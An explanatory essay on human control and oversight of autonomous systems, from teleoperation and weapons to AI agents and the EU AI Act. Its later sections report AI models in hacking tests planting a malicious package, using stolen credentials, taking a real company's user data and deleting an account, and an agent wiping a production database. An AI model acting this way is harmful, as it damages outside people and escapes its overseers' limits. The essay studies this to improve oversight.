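# Human control over autonomous systems: understanding their reasoning and choosing their level of autonomy

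## What autonomy, oversight and control mean

Autonomous systems are machines that act partly on their own. They include rescue robots, armed drones, the guns that defend warships against missiles and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Human control over these systems is the ability of people to make them follow human intentions and to stop them when they do not. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1940s, when they built mechanical arms to handle radioactive material from a safe distance. Roboticists, armed forces, psychologists, lawyers and AI researchers have since taken it up, and they do not all define the same terms in the same way.

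People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Oversight is watching a system's conduct with the authority and means to correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that it must be deliberate, so an organisation has to assign somebody to the job and train them. They judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and milder. Control is broader. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines it as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. This definition covers the person monitoring the system but misses much of what happens before monitoring starts. For example, an engineer who caps a robot's speed has some control over it without ever watching it move. Control in the full sense is therefore the ability to make a system's conduct follow one's intentions, including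 by stopping it or setting limits in advance.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do, whether or not the machine makes choices. Autonomy is the range of decisions a system makes on its own in a given task. A toaster, for example, automates a task but has almost no autonomy.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, led the drafting of the US policy on autonomy in weapons. In the opening chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a book from a NATO headquarters, he says he thinks much of the confusion about autonomy comes from using the word for three separate things: how a person and a machine share command, how sophisticated the machine's decision making is, and which task it performs. A toaster and a land mine both run on simple mechanical switches and need nothing more from a person once active, but only the land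 mine kills people. So we can't judge how much is at stake just from how sophisticated a machine is or whether someone supervises it.

For this reason Scharre calls it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. A driverless car chooses its own route to an address the passenger has given it. A drone may be autonomous in flight, taking off, holding its course and avoiding hills by itself, but still need a person's approval for every shot.

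A system's autonomy also depends on its situation. While its radio link works, an armed drone can refer a decision to its pilot. If the link fails, the drone does whatever its programmers chose beforehand. Scharre lists the options as flying home, continuing reconnaissance, striking fixed targets that a commander has already authorised, hunting for moving targets, or firing back if fired upon. The aircraft and its software have not changed, but the drone may now make a much wider range of decisions alone.

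None of this requires AI. The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, developed in the 1970s as a last defence for ships, work without it. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen writes that once a person switches them on, they search for, track and shoot at anything that fits a profile of features such as speed and angle of approach. Operators set the upper and lower limits of that profile, but the guns also target friendly aircraft that fit it.

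These guns are autonomous under the US Defense Department's definition because, once activated, they select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override them. NATO's definition is stricter. It requires a system to work towards desired goals without outside intervention, on the basis of "acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness". That last phrase is a generous description of a gun's running estimate of where a missile is. Schraagen concludes that machines only ever have bounded autonomy, since people set the parameters within which they act. That seems right for these systems, but it is reassuring only to the extent that those people foresaw the situations the machine would meet.

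The same problem has come up again with AI agents. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI describes agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, which emphasizes the completed task. Anthropic emphasizes who chooses the steps, defining agents as systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. The disagreement matters in practice. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. Some also hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

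### Supervisory control

The basic way to manage a partly autonomous machine is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches, and steps in from time to time while a computer handles the details. This approach came out of work in places too dangerous for people to do the job by hand.

The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan describes the early history of teleoperation in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*. Around 1945, an engineer named Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory built linked arms that let an operator outside a sealed "hot cell" handle radioactive material inside. Motors and hydraulics soon replaced the cables between the arms, and closed-circuit television let the operator sit any distance away. The US Navy and the offshore oil industry then used such arms under water. The technique became well known in 1966, when the remotely operated vehicle CURV recovered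 a hydrogen bomb lost off Palomares, Spain. *Superman*, an MIT report by Brooks and Sheridan, recounts that the crewed submarine Alvin became entangled while marking the bomb. Its crew preferred to keep their distance after that, and CURV attached the lines.

In these machines, a person controlled every movement of the arm by hand, which works badly over a slow link. Sound travels through water at about 1,600 metres a second, so a vehicle that has no cable and must communicate by sound lags one second behind for each 1,600 metres of depth. A coarse video picture takes two seconds more to arrive, by Brooks and Sheridan's figures. Experiments on manipulation in space had already shown that delay could make a task take at least four times as long.

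Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a way around this in 1967, modelled on how a supervisor works with a subordinate. A supervisor plans the work, teaches it, monitors it, corrects it when it goes wrong, and otherwise trusts the subordinate to do it. Similarly, the operator sends a short coded instruction, and a computer on the vehicle handles the fast sensing and movement without the delay. One program for Brooks's system took a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm repeated the cycle. The operator could take over by moving the control stick or stop everything with a button.

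Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control could improve performance even with no delay and a good view, except when the operator used an arm that copied their hand movements and let them feel the forces on the arm. Where people can already control a task well directly, handing part of it to a computer may help little. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) had by then reviewed the whole field by degree of automation, and later numbered scales of autonomy derive from it.

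Sheridan said that engineers automate what they can predict, and "we hope the human supervisor will take care of what we ...".

### A search robot and a database agent

In the first of two invented cases, a fire service sends a tracked robot into an apartment block damaged by an earthquake. The robot maps the rooms, looks for survivors and sends video by radio to an operator in the street. Concrete weakens the signal as the robot goes deeper, so the picture freezes, returns and finally disappears. Brooks and Sheridan wanted an undersea vehicle in that position to be able to continue its task, stop, or return to the surface. In the building, continuing may bring down a slab, stopping may block the only corridor, and returning may abandon somebody the robot has just found.

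In the second case, a company has an AI agent maintain its customer database. The agent speeds up slow searches, installs updates, merges duplicate records and repairs faults at night. Its link to the staff is excellent, but it issues commands faster than anyone can read them, and some are hard to undo.

Something similar happened to PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a coding agent misread a routine task and deleted the live database and its backups, and the service was down for 30 hours. The founder said the agent did this with a single API call to the hosting company (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*). The data was later recovered (TechYes, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted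 our production database"*, 2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is commonly said to be in the loop if they must approve each action, on the loop if they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if they can do neither once the system has started. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made these terms common in the debate on weapons. It defines a weapon with a human in the loop as one that selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, and a weapon with a human on the loop as one that can do both without a command but that an operator can override.

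The database agent can run in any of the three ways. An engineer is in the loop if she must approve every command that changes data before it runs. She is on the loop if she watches the log and can cancel what the agent is doing, and out of the loop if the agent works overnight while nobody is on call. Like the level of autonomy, the person's position can differ from task to task. The search robot's operator may be out of the loop for keeping the robot upright, on the loop for its route, and in the loop for moving rubble.

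An operator's position can also change without anyone choosing to change it. As the radio signal fades, the operator in the street goes from being on the loop to being out of it, although the robot's settings stay the same. Human Rights Watch (2013) counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is technically on the loop but supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of it. The US category of "autonomous weapon system" is broader and includes supervised weapons of every kind. People who use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a weapon is autonomous even when they agree on everything it does.

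### Four ways to intervene

A person in or on the loop can approve, veto, redirect or stop the system's actions. These interventions differ mostly in how much time they need and who bears that burden.

Approval means consenting to an action before it happens. The system waits for as long as the person needs to decide, which delays the task. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends requiring approval for agents' high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Deleting a database is a good example, because it rarely has to happen within a minute. Shooting down a missile, by contrast, is urgent. At least 30 countries have or are developing defensive weapons that fire under human supervision without waiting for consent because, as Scharre explains, the attack would be over before a person could respond adequately.

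With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. The time between the first sign of the action and the point of no return has to cover the delay before the person sees the sign, the time to understand it and decide, and the delay before the command arrives. For the undersea vehicle at 1,600 metres, the picture takes three seconds to reach the surface and the command takes one second to go back down. If the arm will drop its load ten seconds after the first sign, the operator has six seconds to understand and decide. At PocketOS the whole event lasted nine seconds, and since one call set it off, an engineer watching the screen would probably have had no chance to object.

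Redirecting means giving the system a new goal, route or limit while it keeps working. It tends to be the slowest of the four, because the person has to know the system's current plan, what is wrong with it, and which instruction would fix it. For example, before telling a robot to use the other stairwell, an operator needs to know where it is heading and that there is a hole in the floor on the way.

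Stopping a system requires the least understanding of it, because a person can press the button on suspicion alone. But the machine needs time to halt and a safe condition to halt in. An aircraft in flight has no such condition, and a half-finished database update may not either. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists stop switches at three levels (the single task, the session and the whole system) and says agents should not be able to tamper with them. It pairs them with rollback, the ability to undo what an agent has done. Rollback can help when a supervisor intervenes late, but it works much better for records than for physical damage.

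### Who holds control

So far "the person" has mostly meant the operator, who works with the system while it runs. The operator usually shares control with a designer, who decides what the system can do and how it behaves when nobody can reach it, and a commander (in a company, a manager), who decides what it is for and where it may go. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, calls the commander's role "human-in-command". It distinguishes this person, who sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must refer a matter upwards, from the operator, who overrides the system.

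These people intervene at different speeds. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, only the radiologist can act in time to help the current patient, by correcting an AI-written report before it does harm. The system designer looks for a decline in accuracy over many patients and eventually retrains the model. The compliance officer, who enforces the rules, may use patients' reports to insist on the retraining.

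More autonomy often moves a decision from one of these people to another. Scharre observes that a weapon which picks its own targets moves the choice from the fighter on the battlefield to the engineers and testers who wrote and checked its target specifications. The choice is still a human one in a sense, but the people who make it cannot see the battlefield. Similarly, when the search robot loses its radio link, the operator in the street can no longer direct it, and what it does next depends on whoever wrote its instructions for a lost connection, perhaps years earlier and with a different kind of building in mind. Much of the decision to delete live records belongs to the manager who gave the database agent permission to do so.

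Gaube and colleagues name two things a person needs to exercise control: the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the causal influence to carry it out. An operator who can halt the robot but has no idea why it turned left lacks that understanding. An engineer may understand the agent's plan perfectly but, if she reads it a second after the deletion, she can no longer prevent it. Every system of this kind therefore raises the questions of what the person must know and how much the system should decide.

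## When a person is in control and not merely present

A person can approve every action an autonomous system takes and still not control it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the sign, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". They do not count this as human control in any substantive sense. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a person who sits in a room and fires a weapon by pressing a button each time a light bulb comes on, knowing nothing about any of the shots.

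This person lacks what is usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36, which Moyes runs, introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no definition that everyone accepts. Roff and Moyes admit that the word "meaningful" is mostly a placeholder for something negotiators have yet to specify.

Much of the interest in meaningful human control comes from a worry about responsibility. Suppose a weapon that normally complies with the laws of war malfunctions and kills the wrong people. The operator launched it but did not choose those targets, the makers did not launch it, and the weapon itself cannot be held responsible. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation like this, in which no moral agent is responsible.

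The definitions can also be tested on two invented people besides the button presser. The first is a supervisor watching the database agent, which displays each command and runs it two seconds later unless she cancels. The second is a designer who wrote a rule for the search robot months before the earthquake. If the robot loses its radio link, it must wait five minutes and then return the way it came.

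### Informed decisions

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a definition that armed forces could meet, so they began with how people use weapons today. Their definition has three components. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Finally, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

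The difficulty is deciding how much information a person needs to be in control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had asked for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of calling off an attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fought without such awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, and everything on the screen comes from sensors and computers. They still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot weighs the screen against other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation. The button presser also responds to a sort of sensor display, the bulb, but makes no judgement about what it shows.

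Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, discusses a case from the researcher Ekelhof in which a pilot bombs a military compound at night through cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, other people chose the target, checked that it was lawful and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to within range, the onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot agrees, and the bomb steers itself by GPS. Umbrello thinks the pilot knows too little to have meaningful control, and attributes control to the military organisation as a whole.

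Horowitz and Scharre would say that each person is responsible for their own part and may rely on the others, as long as they don't trust them blindly. Both views have a problem if the planners' information goes out of date after take-off, because the pilot cannot see the change through the cloud and the planners have already made their decisions.

Roff and Moyes also want any technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user to have accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings. Someone must start it while that information is still current, there must be a way to intervene in time, and identifiable people must face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

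For weapons, Roff and Moyes add that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack at the level of the fighting, not through a general order from headquarters. Without this rule, they fear, armed forces could stretch the word "attack" to cover a wider area and a longer time, until a commander could no longer predict where the force would fall. They concede that nobody has fixed how large a single attack may be.

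### Tracking and tracing

The discussion so far has treated control as belonging to someone at or near the controls. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead ask whether the whole system of machine, users and makers responds to human reasons.

In the debate about free will, the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street, but cannot, is not responding to reasons in the right way. Somebody who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, and adapt both requirements to it.

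The first becomes tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and asks what would happen if things were different. Say a commander would hold fire if children were present. The system tracks this reason only if both of these are true:

- If children were present, the system would register them and hold fire.
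- If no children were present, it would not register any.

Getting the actual case right is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, rather than features of the animals. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Their second condition, tracing, requires that what a system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. We similarly hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash, even if he was in no state to make decisions at the time, because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

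To meet this condition, the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is still a responsibility gap, because no one in the group has both the necessary knowledge and the necessary sense of responsibility.

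A system can pass both tests of meaningful human control and still do terrible things. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, and it does what she wanted, then it is under meaningful human control and she is guilty. Designers and legislators can also exercise control from a distance, and changing a system's surroundings can bring it under control. For example, a driverless car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under control in a lane that keeps them out.

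The weak point of tracking is the word "relevant", because tracking cannot settle whose reasons a system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who disagree about this can also disagree about whether the system is under control. For example, the fire service may want its robot back, while a survivor in the building would want it to stay.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

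Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, return to the individual. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They give four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button provides none.
- Epistemic access means that the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, how to intervene and what would follow. (Whether "enough" includes the system's reasoning is a separate argument.)
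- Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software might have power, knowledge and self-control, and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

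On this account, power, knowledge and self-control make somebody morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person who also wants to do the job properly. So a company cannot fairly blame somebody for an accident if it gave them a stop button but withheld the knowledge of when to press it.

People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. This is evidence of how people feel, not of who was responsible, but the feeling matters to tracing, which requires someone to recognise that they will have to answer for the outcome.

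### Where the accounts disagree

Only the button presser comes from this literature, so most of the answers below are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Button presser | Supervisor with two seconds | Designer of the lost-link rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Not in control, because there is no informed decision | In control if her training and prior knowledge let her judge the command in time | Contributes to control, but the operator decides whether to use the robot |
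| Roff and Moyes | Not in control, for lack of awareness | In control only if two seconds allows a timely intervention based on accurate information | Can make the robot predictable, but somebody must start it on current information |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not in control, though the weapon may be under somebody else's control | Need not be the one in control, if the agent tracks the right reasons and another person can answer for it | May be the one in control, if the robot tracks the right reasons |
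| Sterz and colleagues | Ineffective, for lack of epistemic access | Effective against dangers she can recognise at once | Had power and knowledge when writing the rule, but knew nothing about this building |

Some of the disagreement disappears when we specify what each account describes. An engineer might wire the bulb to light only for incoming missiles, understand the weapon thoroughly and accept responsibility for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could then say that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that the person pressing the button acts only as a slow switch. Horowitz and Scharre could agree with them about the role of the person pressing the button.

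Roff and Moyes could not accept the arrangement, because nobody judges the individual attack. Others who write about weapons also disagree about this. Asaro thinks a human must decide on each attack close to when it happens. Roorda thinks it is enough for commanders to follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda's principle but doubt that commanders yet understand such weapons well enough.

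Suppose an aftershock cracks the floor behind the robot, the radio link fails, and the rule sends the robot back across the crack. Tracing is satisfied because the designer understood the robot and accepts the blame, but tracking fails because the robot is ignoring a fact that anybody would consider relevant. The designer's control from a distance therefore covers only situations that he foresaw or that the robot can recognise. Those may be nearly all the situations that arise in a fenced factory cell, but not in a collapsed building. There, even the most permissive account gives a strong reason to want somebody who knows the current situation and can act on it.

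Two seconds can be enough time for a supervisor to decide. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision. The overseer can act that quickly because everything that matters is visible at a glance. An overseer can't judge a command to merge 40,000 customer records the same way, because whether it is harmful depends on which records they are.

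Giving operators more time would help, but it would also slow the agent down. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* points out that operators often decide without fully understanding the situation because doing so would take too long, and that this is why they have an automated assistant.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check the system before using it. In their example, a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand, or have someone check for him, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. By the same reasoning, a supervisor who accepts a two-second window without asking whether she can read a command that fast may share responsibility for any bad command she fails to catch. The engineers have a duty to make this easy for her to check.

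### What EU law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into law. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and so prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The 2024 text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, lists what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

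- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need. Under the strictest rule, two people must separately confirm a biometric identification before anybody acts on it, although *EU AI Act human oversight* notes exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

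Sterz and colleagues find that this list covers their conditions of power, knowledge and self-control but says almost nothing about intentions. They also find it uneven, because it names only one of many psychological biases and mentions the system's output but not its input. The button presser would clearly fail to meet the list's requirements. The two-second supervisor is harder to judge, because she has a stop button and the list sets no minimum time for a decision. A court would have to decide whether her oversight was effective.

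No court can do so yet, because the high-risk rules have not started to apply. An amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them was due to apply (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, a timeline updated to October 2026).

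Machinery, which includes many robots, is now regulated separately. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, and according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* these should also apply by 2 August 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. The first, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

### Whether people can do the job

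Ben Green, who examined 41 policy documents from around the world, argued in 2022 that laws like this one give people a job they often cannot do. As Sterz and colleagues summarise the criticism, there is little evidence that adding a human overseer reliably produces better decisions than the person or the machine would make alone. Some people accept wrong outputs, while others trust their own judgement too much and override correct ones. Training people and showing them the machine's confidence help in some studies but not in others.

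Green also worries that a nominal overseer can make a flawed system look legitimate. He wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. Organisations often buy these systems to outperform human experts, yet ask the same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

In reply, Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors. They also describe a way to divide the work, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. The machine acts on the answer if there is only one, and otherwise a person picks from the set. On some tasks this works better than letting the person choose freely. But it is a better argument for teamwork than for oversight, because a person who can choose only from the machine's list cannot correct it when the right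 answer is missing.

Their more general reply is that nobody can say whether oversight works without first defining effective oversight. This is fair, and their four conditions suggest that many failures come from how the job is set up rather than from the person doing it. An overseer with too little time or no working stop button would fail however able she was. Automation bias is harder to design away, because when a system is nearly always right, it is reasonable to pay attention to something else. Under Article 14, overseers are meant to remain aware of this bias, but awareness does not necessarily stop it.

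Green's demand for evidence therefore still applies, and gathering that evidence for a particular person and system need not be hard. The database company could slip some harmful commands into a rehearsal and count how many the supervisor cancels.

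## The argument that control requires knowing a system's reasoning

An overseer has to know enough about a system to correct it, and that knowledge can be of several kinds. Earl Wiener, who studied pilots of computerised airliners in the 1980s, reported that they most often asked what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sorted pilots' difficulties with their flight computers under the same questions. Engineers also ask what internal process produced the action.

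Suppose the database agent is cleaning up customer records. An engineer could know any of the following:

- **What it is doing:** it is merging duplicate records.
- **What it will do next:** it will delete the older record of each pair.
- **Why:** it treats two records with the same phone number as one customer.
- **What its internal process is:** certain calculations inside the model give matching phone numbers a heavy weight.

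She can have some of this knowledge without the rest. She can see from the log that the agent is merging records, but not that families who share a phone are about to lose all their records but one. If she knows why the agent is merging them, she can foresee that error, even if she knows nothing about the calculations. A researcher who has measured the calculations in detail may still be unable to predict what the agent will do next.

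"Reasoning" here means the rules, goals and assumptions about the situation that lead a system to act. For an autopilot, these are mostly its current mode and its target speeds and altitudes. For an AI agent, the nearest thing that people can easily read is its chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Researchers have measured how well that text reflects what determines the model's behavior, with mixed results.

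The argument that control depends on reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To correct a system in time, a person must foresee its errors.
2. The system's past conduct does not reveal the errors it will make in new situations.
3. Its reasoning does reveal them.
4. So control in new situations requires access to that reasoning.

Richard Moyes of Article 36 makes a similar argument about weapons. He says that people who don't sufficiently understand a weapon can't sufficiently predict how it will operate, so they can't make decent legal judgements about using it. He wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons.

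The third premise is that knowing a system's reasoning is one way to foresee its errors, but the conclusion does not follow unless it is the only way. Most objections to the argument propose another way to foresee errors, or a way to keep control without foreseeing them.

### Surprises in the cockpit

The first premise has good support from aviation. Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route the pilots have entered. They sent 887 pilots at one airline a questionnaire asking them to describe times when the system had surprised them, and the 135 who replied described many. Wiener had earlier found that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 were still sometimes surprised by its automation, and Sarter and Woods got similar results.

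One crew had programmed a descent from 31,000 feet. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet, and they did not enter the new cruising altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. By the time the crew had worked out why, they were well past that point. They started the descent themselves, and the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The pilots could see what the aircraft was doing and that it was wrong, but they lost time because they did not know the reason.

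Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, if an aircraft climbs too steeply while holding a set vertical speed, the system switches modes to protect the aircraft's airspeed, which can dramatically change the rate of climb.

Sarter and Woods next put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Just before take-off, each pilot explained how to abort it at 40 knots. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull back the throttles, reverse the engines and brake. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the engines towards take-off power, so if it stays connected, it moves the throttles forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. When the experimenters asked them directly about this, three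 of the 16 realised their mistake, and two were unsure and suggested holding the throttles back by hand.

A person who does not foresee the machine's response can therefore make a sensible correction and have the machine undo it, as the first premise predicts. But one of the four pilots who gave the right answer did so for a reason that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. He would have disconnected the autothrottle because he thought it was standard procedure, without knowing what would happen otherwise, and this would still have stopped the aircraft. A memorised procedure can replace understanding as long as somebody else has foreseen the situation and written the procedure.

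In the same flight, the experimenters cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Two indications vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. They lacked the most basic kind of knowledge, which is knowing what the system was doing. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can work around such gaps for years because they tend to use a few familiar modes and rarely meet the situations in which the gaps matter.

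The simulator study was small, and the pilots described what they would do in the aborted take-off instead of doing it. But the surprises were common, and the US aviation regulator's human factors team also heard about them frequently, according to a 1996 report quoted in *Understanding Autoflight*. They also continued in aircraft newer than those of the 1980s. AeroSafety World (2008) cites Boeing researchers who counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes on a typical airliner, with rules so complex that pilots sometimes had trouble anticipating the flight path.

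Even so, the first premise is too strong. People can correct an error they did not foresee if they notice it quickly and have something safe to fall back on. In 1997 Warren Vanderburgh, an American Airlines captain, gave a training talk about pilots who had come to depend on the magenta course line on their displays. According to the pilots' association AOPA, he told them to switch to less automation when they needed to. A pilot who starts flying by hand does not have to know why the computer was going wrong.

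The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that to intervene, a supervisor needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link. Foreseeing what a system will do gives the supervisor more time. That matters much more to a pilot aborting a take-off, or an engineer whose agent can delete a database in one call, than to a pilot at cruising altitude with working manual controls.

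### Errors that testing did not reveal

The second premise is that a system's good record is a poor guide to how it will behave in new situations. The best recent evidence comes from four incidents in which versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic (2026) published a long assessment of the incidents in September.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The testers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

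In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code in a software package that it expected its target to install. It spent much of the run trying to open an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It eventually succeeded and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them, which belonged to a security company, leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database.

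In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information on its assigned target, a fictional company. It then came across a real company with almost the same name, downloaded that company's user data and deleted an account.

Testing before release had not revealed misconduct this severe, though Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, such as a model recklessly searching for credentials. The company had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits, so the situation was new in the sense the premise requires.

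Once the testers knew what to look for, they could create the situation deliberately. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. These rates are hard to interpret, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the setting was fake. Still, they suggest that the second premise should be weaker. Past conduct can reveal errors in the kinds of situation that testers have thought of, but situations they haven't anticipated remain a problem.

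A single run can also give a false impression of how a model usually behaves. In one incident, an unreleased research model broke into an outside system, recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs, so the first run did not show that the model reliably stops when it realises a target is real.

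Anthropic is judging its own products here, although METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents. Anthropic's findings rest on a handful of runs, which the company then replayed many times. That is probably a bigger limitation than self-interest, since the findings are unflattering to the company.

### What the models' reasons revealed

The same incidents can be used to test the third premise, because the models wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Mythos 5 settled on its plan to upload a malicious package between its 60th and 69th actions, and published the package at around the 1,400th. Anyone following its reasoning would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop it. Many of the actions in between, such as registering an email address, look fairly innocent to someone who doesn't know the plan.

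Knowing a system's reasons can also show a supervisor which correction will work. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website, but it took the target to be part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the run with different evidence and measured how often the model kept interacting with the real system. It did so in about 69% of cases when nothing was changed, and in 67% when Anthropic added a domain registration record of an established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero. A supervisor who knew the model's reasons would therefore have told it that it had no permission, since telling it that the company was real would probably have achieved nothing.

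This strongly supports the premise, but evidence from Mythos 5 points the other way. The model's stated reason for going ahead was that the internet around it was a simulation. If that was its actual reason, signs that the internet was real should have held it back. When Anthropic added such signs just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned its original route every time only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet.

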